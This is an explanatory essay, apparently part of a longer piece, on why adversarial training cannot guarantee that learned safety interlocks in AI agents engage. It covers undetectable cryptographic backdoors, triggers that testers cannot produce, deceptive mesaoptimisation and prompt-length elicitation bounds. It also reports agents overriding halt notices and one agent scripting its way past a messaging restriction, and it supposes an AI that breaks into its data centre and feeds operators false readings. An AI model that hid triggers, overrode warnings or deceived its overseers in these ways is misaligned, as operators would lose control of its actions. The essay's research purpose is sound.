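# Why adversarial training cannot guarantee that an AI system's safety interlocks will engage

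## Learned safety interlocks and how adversarial training works

A safety interlock blocks or stops an action when a specified dangerous condition holds. A simple example is the guard on a factory machine. OSHAcademy's training course *Introduction to Machine Guarding* describes a design in which opening the guard cuts the power, the machine cannot start again until the guard is back in place, and closing the guard should not by itself restart the machine. Other interlocks use sensors and relays, or control software. A car that will not start until its driver passes a breath test also has an interlock.

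Engineers also have to consider what happens when the interlock itself breaks. They call a design fail-safe if a fault leaves the equipment in a state that does little or no harm. On a railway semaphore, a horizontal arm means stop. A cable holds the arm up while the line is clear, so if the cable snaps, the arm drops to stop under its own weight. Truck brakes work in a similar way, with air pressure holding them off so that a leak puts them on. Fail-safe design does not make failure impossible, and it does not protect against somebody who defeats the device on purpose, as operators did in many of the recorded accidents that involve interlocks. However, an inspector can test the semaphore's response to a broken cable by cutting the cable and checking that the arm drops.

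### Learned and enforced interlocks

Many AI systems depend on learned interlocks, which exist only as trained behaviour of the model. For example, a company might use an agent, a language model connected to tools so that it can carry out a task step by step, to free disk space on its servers by deleting old files. One server returns a message saying that it is in live use and that automated work on it must stop. If the developer has trained the agent to stop at such warnings and report to its operator, that habit is a learned interlock. An enforced interlock against the same danger sits outside the model, in software or hardware, and works whatever the model does. It could be a program that closes the connection when the warning appears, or an account without permission to delete anything on live machines.

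A learned interlock has no safe default state. The same network produces both the delete commands and the decision to stop, and if it fails to produce that decision, it issues the next delete command. From outside, the failure looks like ordinary work. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), which concerns agents that can modify themselves, uses the word interlock for a protected layer, "not merely another learned preference", because a gate that the agent can loosen gives no protection. *Norms at a Price* (2026) argues that training by reward can produce conditional compliance at best, since the trained behaviour may vary with the chance of detection, whereas an external limit works by making the forbidden action unavailable. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that whether a deletion is permissible depends on the authority the operator has granted,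 and that a mechanism at the tool call can hold a record of that grant which the model lacks. These claims all rest on argument rather than measurement.

Enforced interlocks fail too. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of people who build software-engineering agents, one participant described an agent that wrote scripts for nearly an hour until it found a vulnerability and bypassed a restriction on broadcasting messages. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) explains that in a harness, the program that runs a model and carries out its tool calls, a stop command has to race against tools, retries and helper agents already under way. One stop test of the harness it describes failed once in ten grouped runs, and the cause was not found. Still, an engineer can read a harness's code and test each phase separately. Developers use learned interlocks anyway because simple rules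 cannot identify many dangerous conditions. For example, a permission setting cannot distinguish a poisoner's question about poisons from a student's.

### Missed warnings and overridden warnings

The server agent can fail in two ways. It may miss the warning, which is one line among hundreds in the output, or it may recognise the warning but override it and keep deleting. Here, "recognise" means only that the warning leaves a trace in what the model writes or in its internal activity.

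In *OpenSkillRisk*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents missed a risk and how often they recognised it but went ahead. They collected 263 risky "skills" (packages of instructions and code that anyone can publish for agents to use) from public marketplaces and gave agents harmless tasks involving them in a sealed test environment. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out the risky action without any sign of recognising the risk in 14.07% of cases, and recognised the risk but went ahead in 3.04%. The figures for GPT-5.4 were 16.73% and 2.66%, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro 18.63% and 7.98%. Missed risks outnumbered overridden ones by roughly two to six times. This split is approximate, because an agent that registered the risk but wrote nothing about it would count as unaware, while one that gave its warning only after the damage would count as aware.

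Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *AURA-Eval*. They cut recorded agent runs short at a dangerous decision, asked 20 models for the next thought and the next action, and had a panel of language models judge each separately. When models acted unsafely, their thoughts most often showed no recognition of the risk before they carried out the request. Recognition helped but did not ensure a safe action. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, spelled out the harmful consequence in its reasoning, about half of its actions were still unsafe. Small changes in circumstances also had a large effect. Of 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely, 45 turned unsafe once the researchers removed the chance to review the action before it took effect. The judgements of recognition deserve some caution, because human annotators agreed with one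 another on only 64% of them, compared with 89% for whether the action was safe.

Older models had a wider gap between knowing about a risk and acting on that knowledge. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on the same risks in three forms. The agents recognized a dangerous action over 98% of the time when asked about it in the abstract. They spotted the danger in a concrete record of actions 60 to 88% of the time, depending on the model, and acted safely when placed in the situation themselves only 5 to 26% of the time. Tang and colleagues built all three tests from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the last figure does not estimate how often agents act safely in everyday work, but the comparison between the three forms is more reliable.

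Overriding can take odd forms. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports agents that used the language of refusal while making the prohibited tool call. The nearest real counterpart to the server agent is in Munirathinam's *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026). Two OpenAI models did not mention a halt notice that appeared in a tool's output. They acknowledged the same notice when it appeared in the conversation, but did not obey it. Agents can also act against their own judgment when there is no danger. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), Zhang, Wan and colleagues found that agents which had correctly judged a tool's results useless mostly kept querying it.

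*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this is possible. In three small open models, the study found one direction in the internal activity that tracked whether a request was harmful and a different one that tracked whether the model would refuse. Some attacks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged. An agent that misses a warning needs training on more and stranger examples of warnings, whereas an agent that registers the warning but overrides it needs training that changes its response. A search that records only whether the agent stopped cannot distinguish between these two failures.

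### From safety fine-tuning to adversarial training

Learned interlocks come from safety fine-tuning. A developer first trains a model to predict text, using a very large collection of it, which gives the model knowledge and fluency but no settled habit of refusing or stopping. The developer then trains it further on a much smaller set of chosen cases, either by showing it the right response or by rewarding good responses and penalising bad ones. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives an example of the reward method, in which agents lost part of the reward for a task if they exceeded their permissions. Under restricted permissions, the original model completed the task safely in 72.9% of attempts. Training on the task alone lowered this to 25.0%, while training with the penalty raised it to 91.7%. Fine-tuning can evidently greatly strengthen or weaken such a habit. The remaining 8.3% may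 include attempts that failed at the task without exceeding permissions.

Ordinary fine-tuning covers the cases that its developers thought of. Adversarial training goes looking for others. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, whose own test case was a filter that keeps injuries out of machine-written stories, set out the loop in a form that carries over to the server agent:

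1. Attack. People or programs search for inputs on which the current model fails. They might word the warning unusually, put it in another language, or bury it in a long log.
2. Label. Somebody decides, for each case, what the right behaviour was. Perhaps the warning had expired and the agent was right to continue.
3. Retrain. The developer trains a model on the new cases together with the old ones.
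4. Repeat. The attackers start again on the retrained model, since what fooled its predecessor may no longer work.

For labelling, Ziegler and colleagues make the strong assumption that an oversight process can reliably recognise a catastrophe in any new example during training, even if it takes too many resources to run on every output after release. They argue that training pushes the model away from catastrophic failures if the attacks sufficiently cover the inputs that would cause them, but none of the four steps measures this coverage.

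### The objective and its allowed set

The standard mathematical statement of adversarial training comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An input $x$ and its correct answer $y$ come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of ordinary cases, $\delta$ is a change to the input, and the loss $L$ is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each input that makes the model do worst. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses the parameters that make the average of those worst losses over all inputs as small as possible.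 A survey, *Adversarial Training* (2024), still gives this as the common formulation.

The protection this gives depends on $\mathcal{S}$, the set of allowed changes. For images, Mądry and colleagues let every pixel change by no more than a small fixed amount, so that the picture looks much the same to a person. If the loss on an image stays small for every change in that set, then by definition no allowed attack can fool the model on that image. This guarantee covers nothing outside the set, and even a harmless-looking rotation can fall outside it. The average of the worst losses can also be low while the loss on a few rare inputs is large.

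Mądry and colleagues searched for the allowed change that produced the highest loss. They started at a random allowed change, computed which small step would raise the loss most, took it, moved back inside the allowed set if the step had led out, and repeated. From 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, the search ended at very similar losses. They took this as evidence that other gradient-following attacks would do little better, but granted that isolated points with much higher losses could exist. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best models correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits but only 46% of small colour photographs. Training therefore left the worst-case loss on photographs far from zero, even though the set of allowed changes was simple to define.

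Such a set is hard to write down for language. A warning to the server agent can have any wording and appear anywhere in a record of any length, next to any other text. Ziegler and colleagues put no limit on the form of their adversarial examples, which suits the aim of avoiding every feasible failure. But in practice, the maximum is then taken only over the examples the attackers try. The formula still describes the aim of the training, but it no longer provides the guarantee that made it attractive for images.

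### Terms for attacks and tests

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to get it to do something its developer trained it to refuse, as when the operator of the server agent persuades it to delete files despite the warning. In a prompt injection, the instructions come from material the model reads while working. For example, a file on the server might contain a line stating that warnings no longer apply, and the user may not know about it. Trigger is a broader term for any input or circumstance that switches a behaviour on. It need not be hostile, and a change in the format of the logs could be one. Researchers sometimes deliberately train a trigger into a model to study it, and this is called a planted trigger, or backdoor.

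A static test uses a fixed set of inputs chosen in advance, while in an adaptive attack the attacker studies the specific defence and adjusts to it. A model can do very well on a static test because its training covered inputs of the same kind. When a filter screens inputs or actions, its dangerous error is the false negative, where it passes a dangerous case as safe.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, which Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting the undesirable behaviour. Some studies count attempts and others count target behaviours, which can greatly change the rate. An attack that works on 5% of attempts has an expected success rate of 64% if the tester makes twenty independent attempts and records a success when any of them works. The judge, often another language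 model, also makes errors. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that rates from different studies often do not support the comparisons people make with them, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that such measurement choices can change the conclusions even within one benchmark.

### Three claims about the result

After several rounds of the loop, the developer of the server agent might claim that the known failures are fixed. Because the list of known failures is finite, the developer can check this by rerunning every case, several times each if the model's output varies between runs, and seeing whether the agent now stops.

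A stronger claim is that new failures are harder to find. The evidence for this is a measure of effort, such as how many hours or attempts an attacker needs to make the agent continue past a warning again. That measurement applies only to the kind of attacker and tools tested, and a different attacker may need far less effort.

The strongest claim is that no failure remains, so the agent will stop at every warning it could encounter, including kinds nobody has yet imagined. An operator who wants to rely on the trained stop as a machinist relies on the guard needs this claim to be true. A search that finds no failures establishes it only if the search covered every case.

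## Theoretical limits of training on the failures one has found

### The coverage argument

Suppose the developer has tried a million warnings on the server agent and trained it until it stops at every one. Many different models would get the same perfect result. One would stop at any warning whatsoever. Another would stop at all the warnings on the list but keep deleting if a warning contained some odd string of characters that nobody thought to try. Training works from the loss, and the developer can compute the loss only on inputs in the training set. Let $T$ be the set of inputs tried and $y_x$ the right response to input $x$. If two models $f$ and $g$ respond in the same way to every input in $T$, then

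$$\sum_{x\in T} L(f(x),\,y_x)=\sum_{x\in T} L(g(x),\,y_x)$$

no matter how much $f$ and $g$ differ outside $T$. The data cannot choose between them. When the attackers find a new failure and add it to $T$, they rule out every model that fails on that input, but they leave all the models that fail only somewhere else.

Many models can fit the training data equally well, but training produces only one of them. Which one depends on the design of the network, its starting parameters, the order of the examples and any extra penalty, such as one on large parameter values. Together these factors favour some models over others, and so determine how the trained model generalises to new inputs. In ordinary use this works well. An agent trained on thousands of warnings will usually stop at a new one with familiar wording, although nothing in the data required it to. But the developer did not design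 this preference with rare warnings in mind, and testing can check it only on the inputs that somebody tries.

*Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, an essay about trained models that pursue goals of their own, argues that penalising bad behaviour wherever a search finds it could produce a model that behaves badly only where the search does not look, instead of one that never behaves badly. This might happen because the model influences its own training, or because the goals that produce such behaviour are easier to learn than the intended one, especially if the intended one is complicated. The essay gives both explanations a good chance of being true, but it relies on argument and is presented as unfinished thinking. *Giving AIs safe motivations* argues more cautiously that getting a model to follow instructions on safe inputs helps only if the developer also has sound evidence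 about how that behaviour carries over to other inputs. A model that faked good behaviour would make that evidence unreliable.

The coverage argument does not depend on any claim about goals. It applies equally to accidental defects, as when an agent has learned to recognise warnings by the word "warning" and continues past a notice that does not use it.

### Counting possible triggers

A short calculation shows how little of the input space a search can cover. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers 20 tokens long is

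$$50{,}000^{20}\approx 9.5\times 10^{93}$$

or about $10^{94}$. A developer who ran a trillion trials ($10^{12}$) without repeating any would cover about one part in $10^{82}$. Ten times as much computing power would improve this to one part in $10^{81}$.

This assumes that only one exact sequence triggers the failure, but many failures can be triggered by far more sequences. Suppose the agent fails whenever one particular token appears anywhere in a 20-token warning. About one random sequence in 2,500 contains that token, so a few thousand blind trials would probably find the failure. If the failure requires two specific tokens in a row, about one sequence in 130 million triggers it, and a trillion trials would find it thousands of times. If it requires three, about one sequence in seven trillion triggers it, and a trillion trials would probably miss it. The chance that blind search finds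 a failure therefore depends on the share of inputs that trigger it.

One objection is that attackers do not search blindly and training does not treat each input separately. An attacker who can see inside the model can compute which change of token would make the failure more likely, make that change, and repeat. If each correct token measurably raises the chance of failure, the attacker can settle the 20 positions one at a time, trying up to 50,000 tokens in each. That takes at most a million trials instead of $10^{94}$. Training also affects untested inputs, because an agent that has learned to stop at some warnings in Finnish will probably stop at many others in Finnish.

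The objection is right about a large class of triggers. It holds where the model becomes gradually more likely to fail as the input approaches the trigger, for example as a warning sits deeper in a long log, and where an untried trigger resembles one that training has covered. It does not hold for a trigger that has no effect until it is complete, just as a password check rejects an almost correct password and a wildly wrong one alike. The objection also fails for triggers unlike anything in the search, such as a message format that a software company introduces a year after the agent's release.

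Ordinary training probably would not produce a password-like trigger by accident. Training adjusts a network in response to examples, so it does not reinforce a mechanism that never affects an output during training. Such a trigger is more likely to come from someone who inserted it, or from a model capable enough to reason about its own situation and apply a condition that no example taught it. A gap around a new message format can arise without tampering or such a capable model.

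### Triggers that a trainer cannot produce

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an extreme example in his essay *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), which is quoted in the discussion of *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*. A model picks a cryptographic puzzle, factoring RSA-2048, and behaves badly only when it sees a solution. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public factoring contest. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody had published when Christiano wrote.

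The model can easily check a solution by multiplying two numbers and comparing the result with the one it has stored, but finding the solution takes far more computing power than anyone was able to apply. Even a developer who knows exactly how the model works, including which puzzle it uses, cannot write an input on which it misbehaves, and therefore cannot train on one. After release, somebody may eventually factor the number and publish the result, and the model will misbehave when it reads the factors. Christiano calls the example silly, but it shows that a developer can understand a failure completely and still be unable to produce an input to train on.

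In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Evan Hubinger extends the example to any condition that is easier to check than to produce. For example, a model trained on a lot of web text could work out roughly when a document was written and behave differently on anything later than its training data. A developer can put a false date on a test document but cannot fill it with next year's news. For some conditions, nobody knows whether any input meets them. A comment on *Some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* suggests a text whose SHA-512 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from the text, is all zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has proved it. A developer who found this condition inside a model could not show that it describes a possible failure.

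Another comment there proposes that the attacker edit the model instead of the input. If part of the network amounts to "if the factors appear, misbehave", a small edit could remove the condition and expose the behaviour. One difficulty raised in the discussion is that the method might wrongly flag useful abilities, such as predicting what a hostile opponent would do. Another is that the check could be so tangled into the network that no small edit would trigger the misbehaviour, since determining whether two circuits compute the same function generally takes a great deal of computation.

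In an exchange on the AI Alignment Forum, Rein objects to the claim that conditions like the one in Christiano's example guarantee the model an advantage over its testers, because for many problems checking and producing are equally difficult. The objection seems right. The example shows that some conditions favour the model, but whether the difference between test and deployment is one of them depends on the case. The operator of the server agent could record a month of real logs and replay them, so that each test input matched a real one exactly, but these tests would cover only what had already happened.

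### Training on descriptions of inputs

Relaxed adversarial training, which Christiano suggested and Hubinger worked out in more detail, is meant to deal with triggers that nobody can produce. The attacker can describe an input instead of supplying one. For example, anyone can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Christiano calls such a description a pseudo-input. An overseer estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit the description, and training penalises the model if the predicted behaviour is bad. *Latent Adversarial Training* notes that the search can then cover whole distributions of inputs instead of single ones. The latent variant alters the model's internal activity directly.

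Christiano set two requirements. A model must be able to behave acceptably on every permitted description without too much difficulty, and the attacker must be able to find a description on which the model fails, if there is one. These requirements conflict if the attacker may write anything. "An input that would make the model want to kill everyone" is easy to write, and no model could pass a test on it. Christiano therefore restricted the kinds of description allowed. Hubinger replaced most of that restriction with a weighting by probability. For a description $d$, the overseer estimates

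$$P(\text{an input fits } d)\times P(\text{the model fails}\mid \text{the input fits } d)$$

where both probabilities concern the inputs that the model will meet after release. If the overseer puts the chance that the factors turn up in the agent's logs at 1%, and the chance of failure in that case at 90%, the product is 0.9%. A far-fetched description adds little to the penalty even if the model would certainly fail on it.

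Both probabilities are hard to estimate. Judging how likely an input is to fit the description requires a good understanding of what inputs the model will encounter. The overseer cannot estimate the probability of failure by sampling inputs and watching the model, because sampling might require the factors. It has to judge from the network's internal workings, so the method needs interpretability tools that work even when a network's structure is misleading. Hubinger uses a strengthened version of the model itself as the overseer, so a defective model might approve its own defects. One remedy he suggests is to have an earlier version, one the developer trusts, act as the overseer. If that version finds a problem, the developer searches the saved versions for the point where the problem entered, and retrains from just before it.

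Hubinger offers all this as a research agenda. His *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes relaxed adversarial training in at least two of the proposals it compares. The method is attractive because one description can cover an enormous number of inputs, including some that nobody can write. However, the developer no longer observes the failure and has to rely on an estimate of it, which is only as good as the overseer and its tools.

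### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that password-like triggers can be impossible to find in practice. For example, a bank might pay an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for loan applications. A dishonest company could deliver a classifier that works normally while keeping a secret key. The key would let the company get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

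One way to hide a backdoor in a classifier uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can feasibly forge one. A company can add such a check to its classifier, which then treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check changes the classifier's answer. Otherwise the classifier gives its original answer. A tester without the secret key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This remains true if the tester reads the classifier's code, although the tester might then notice the signature check. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography relies on the same unproved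 assumption.

A further construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the parameters and the training data. The company runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that set the network's first layer. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works for two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, and the other assumes that a particular kind of faint pattern in random data is hard to find.

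These results limit any form of adversarial training, including future ones. Suppose a perfect method produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool. A dishonest trainer could instead deliver a classifier that gives the same answers on every input a tester can feasibly find, but that can be fooled by a small change to any input. Further training by the customer may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network, with one extra layer and roughly the same size, so that its outputs stay the same but its gradient is exactly zero for every loss. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters, so a zero gradient means no adjustment, and even many rounds of adversarial training would leave the network unchanged. A careful customer would probably notice this and could train a new network from scratch.

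The cryptographic assumptions are fairly safe, but the other assumptions only partly fit present systems. A dishonest trainer is a realistic worry for a company that downloads a model from a stranger, but much less so for a developer that trains its own. The proofs concern classifiers with two possible answers, not language models that write text and call tools. The backdoor that cannot be detected even by full inspection of the network works when the first layer stays random, whereas developers normally train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether that backdoor could survive further training, and they do not show that honest training ever produces such a trigger. Still, a customer who can only test a model from an untrusted source cannot certify that it is free of triggers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore discuss remedies that do not rely on detection, such as verifying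 the whole training run, including its random numbers, or adding noise to the inputs.

### Prompts that bring out rare behaviour

A dishonest trainer plays no part in the theorem of Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They ask what happens when ordinary safety training makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They give each sentence a behaviour score from $-1$ (very bad) to $+1$ (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

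$$\mathbb{P}=\alpha\,\mathbb{P}_-+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+$$

Here $\mathbb{P}_-$ is a badly behaved component, $\mathbb{P}_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad component before the model reads any prompt. In these terms, safety training lowers $\alpha$.

The theorem has two main conditions. The bad component must have an average score no higher than some negative number $\gamma$, whatever prompt comes before. The two components must also stay distinguishable. When somebody draws text from the bad component, each new sentence must on average favour that component over the good one by more than $\beta$, measured as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. If both conditions hold, then for any small $\epsilon$ some prompt brings the model's average score below $\gamma+\epsilon$, and a prompt of

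$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha}+\log\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\log 4\right)$$

sentences is long enough.

The proof works because a language model fits its continuation to the text so far. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds that the text came from that component by roughly $e^{\beta}$, so a few sentences can offset a tiny starting weight. If $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 20, which means a weight of about one in 500 million, with $\beta=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of 2.4 sentences. If further adversarial training made the weight a thousand times smaller, the length would rise only to 3.1 sentences. Generating a thousand answers and keeping the best-behaved one would add the same 0.7 of a sentence. A fixed instruction to behave well, placed before the user's text, increases the prompt length in proportion to the instruction's own length.

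Wolf and colleagues tested the mechanism on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They could not extract real components from it, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the bad behaviour and drew prompts from that copy. The fitted values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ predicted that about three sentences would be enough, and the original model began to show the behaviour after prompts of similar length. A protective instruction delayed this by about one sentence. The behaviours were attitudes, such as a lack of agreeableness and opposition to immigration, so the experiment does not show that dangerous actions are equally easy to bring out. The estimate of $\beta$ was about five times higher after safety training than before it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out with a prompt.

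In their abstract, Wolf and colleagues describe their result as covering any behaviour that has a finite probability. A language model usually gives some minute probability to every possible text, so on that wording almost any behaviour could be elicited. The theorem, however, requires the model to contain a component that stays bad after every prompt and remains distinguishable from the rest. A minute probability of one bad sentence does not establish this, because the server agent might issue one wrong command and then correct itself. Any distribution can be written as a mixture, but whether a current model contains such a component is an empirical question, which Wolf and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem also concerns only the next sentence from a model with fixed parameters, and does not cover a filter or permission check outside the model.

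Where the conditions do hold, the developer can find the failures, unlike in Christiano's example, because prompts drawn from a badly behaved copy will produce them. But training on those prompts may lower $\alpha$ without bringing it to zero, and an attacker can offset a thousandfold reduction by adding less than one sentence to the prompt.

### What a real guarantee covers

Robustness can sometimes be proved, as it can with randomised smoothing. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this method as a defence against backdoors, and Cohen and colleagues had earlier proposed a similar technique for robustness in general. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and combines the answers. Two nearly identical pictures produce nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so their combined answers must be close, however strangely the classifier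 behaves on any single copy.

The size of the effect depends on how much the two collections overlap. Suppose the noise is Gaussian and somebody alters a picture by a total distance of one tenth of the noise's standard deviation. The share of noisy copies that the classifier puts in any category can change by at most 4 percentage points. If 90% of the noisy copies of a road sign come out as "stop", at least 86% of the noisy copies of the altered sign must too, so the majority answer is still "stop". In practice, a computer estimates these shares from a finite sample, which leaves a small, calculable chance of error.

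This proof covers infinitely many altered pictures without anybody testing them. It holds even if training went badly or a dishonest company built the classifier. However, it applies only to pictures within a fixed distance of a given picture. Adding more noise increases that distance but makes the answers less accurate. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows the distance can design a backdoor that needs a larger change to trigger it. Their proof that the smoothed answers remain accurate also assumes, roughly, that inputs close together usually have the same right answer.

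For text, a developer might measure distance by the number of tokens replaced. A proof that covered any two replacements in a 20-token warning would apply to about $5\times10^{11}$ texts, which is still only about one part in $2\times10^{82}$ of all 20-token texts. The larger problem is that this distance does not track which response a text calls for. The same harmful request in English and in Finnish may have no token in common, which puts the two versions as far apart as this measure allows. The notices "this server is now live" and "this server is not live" differ by one word but call for opposite responses, so a proof that the agent treats them alike would show that it gets one of them wrong.

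Some requests have identical wording but different right answers, such as a question about poisons asked by a student and by a poisoner, and no measure of distance between texts can separate them. To certify that a model refuses harmful requests, the developer would first need an exact rule for deciding whether any text, in any circumstances, is a harmful request. If that rule were fast enough to run on every request, the developer could enforce it outside the model instead of relying on the model's training.

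## Controlled experiments with filters and game players

Researchers have tried to measure how much protection several rounds of adversarial training give in practice, a question that theory does not settle. Their controlled experiments first tested a filter for stories and then programs that play the board game Go.

### A filter for injuries in stories

Redwood Research, a non-profit AI alignment laboratory, wanted to build a system that would never produce one particular kind of bad output, whatever input it received. In the project, which Ziegler and colleagues described in 2022, a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. The researchers defined a "catastrophe" as any continuation that injured a character. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated how likely each continuation was to contain a new injury. If the score was above a threshold, the system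 discarded the sentence and generated another. The block was enforced, but it depended on a trained network to recognise injuries.

No program can define an injury exactly, so people had to label the examples. This also made automated attacks much less useful. A program can alter a violent passage until the classifier accepts it, but a person then has to check whether the altered passage still contains an injury.

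The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, about a tenth of them injurious, and then attacked it in three rounds. Contractors first wrote 1,492 examples by hand while watching the classifier's score. GPT-3, a large language model, then paraphrased these examples to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors made 4,904 rewrites of injurious passages, using a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the score. Labellers judged 46% of the manual examples, 21% of the paraphrases and 62% of the rewrites to be injurious, so the classifier had correctly accepted many of the supposed failures.

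The team trained a new classifier after each round, so it had four to compare, including the original. It removed one ordinary passage from the training data for every adversarial one it added. This kept the number of passages the same, so any difference between the classifiers would come from the kind of examples, not their number.

The team also set a very conservative threshold. The filter discarded any continuation that scored above roughly 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas in the attack rounds an injurious passage counted as a success if it scored below 0.05. At this setting the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but the quality of the stories hardly dropped. Raters preferred filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

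The strict threshold did little harm because a story can continue in many acceptable ways. In the podcast episode *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler said he would not expect this to hold for a task with a narrower goal. The server agent, for example, may have only one correct next command, and a filter that rejected a quarter of correct commands would often stop it from working.

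### Longer attacks, unchanged ordinary failures

Adversarial training made the classifier harder to fool. Contractors with the rewriting tool took an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 26 minutes in the final version. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The increase without the tool is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 3.5 times.

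Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks found against the other three. The final classifier caught most passages that had fooled the earlier ones, but the passages that fooled it worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers. The remaining weaknesses had mostly been there from the start, and three rounds of attack had not removed them.

Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary text. The team collected 100,033 new passages, of which 2,447 were injurious. Three of the classifiers each missed two of the injurious passages, and the other missed three. With failure rates this low, it would take a much larger sample to show which classifier is better. The original classifier did as well as the rest at its own strict threshold, so adversarial training cannot explain the low failure rate.

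Ziegler gave Filan a reason for measuring both attack time and ordinary failures. A system that behaved well only in training might misbehave once there was a clear sign that it had been released, and attack time roughly measures how well it resists such a change in circumstances. It might instead misbehave at random, too rarely for anyone to notice during training, and only the failure rate on ordinary inputs would reveal this.

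The classifier's miss rate also differs from the failure rate of the whole system. Suppose that a share $p$ of the possible continuations of a story are injurious, and that the classifier passes a share $m$ of these and rejects a share $r$ of the harmless ones. Since the system keeps drawing until the classifier accepts something, the chance that the accepted sentence is injurious is

$$\frac{p\,m}{p\,m+(1-p)(1-r)}$$

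With $m=0.1\%$ and $r=25\%$, a story in which 2.4% of continuations are injurious ends with an injury about once in 30,000 times. If 90% are injurious, as might happen in the middle of a fight, it ends with an injury about once in 84 times. The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but in the fight scene it has to reject many more injurious continuations before a harmless one comes up.

### The team's later verdict

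Redwood's researchers later wrote that they had fallen well short of their aim and that their first announcement had been too positive. They still saw failures when they sampled stories at random, and some remaining failures were egregious. After the paper came out, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tools and produced a continuation that plainly described a man's violent death. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass.

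The paper reported that failures became milder as training went on, but this finding rested on one researcher's ratings of ten passages per classifier. The team also told contractors to push the score as low as they could while keeping an injury in the text, which led them towards borderline cases. The mildness may therefore be due as much to the contractors' instructions as to the classifier.

Poor choices in the training could explain the result, so the team did not regard the project as proof that adversarial training fails. The classifier may have been too small to learn much from the attacks. With the cutoff at 50%, it judged more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although labellers had found most such rewrites injurious. Contractors also reused a few simple tactics, and the team updated the classifier only once while collecting these rewrites, so a tactic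 could keep working for a long time. The team suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the project's own attacks.

They also concluded that they had chosen the wrong kind of failure to study. The classifier let an injury through whenever it failed to recognize that the text described one, and a more capable model should make fewer such mistakes. When a reader had GPT-3 work through the violent passage step by step, the model found the injury. The team replied that this was unsurprising, because the passage had come from an attack on a different model.

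The researchers worried more about a system that understands a danger and goes ahead anyway, for example by breaking into the data centre that runs it and feeding its operators false readings. A weak model could hardly do this by accident, and a model capable of doing it would already understand enough to avoid it. The researchers saw this as a reason for optimism, provided that training supplies the right incentives.

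This distinction resembles the one between missed and overridden warnings on the server. The story project studied missed dangers, so it provides little evidence about overridden ones. To study overridden dangers, the team suggested counting only vividly described injuries and training the story model itself. A model could then fail only if it knew how to describe an injury.

### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

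The rules of Go decide who has won, so researchers need no labellers and have no borderline cases. The best programs are also far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself and chooses moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations.

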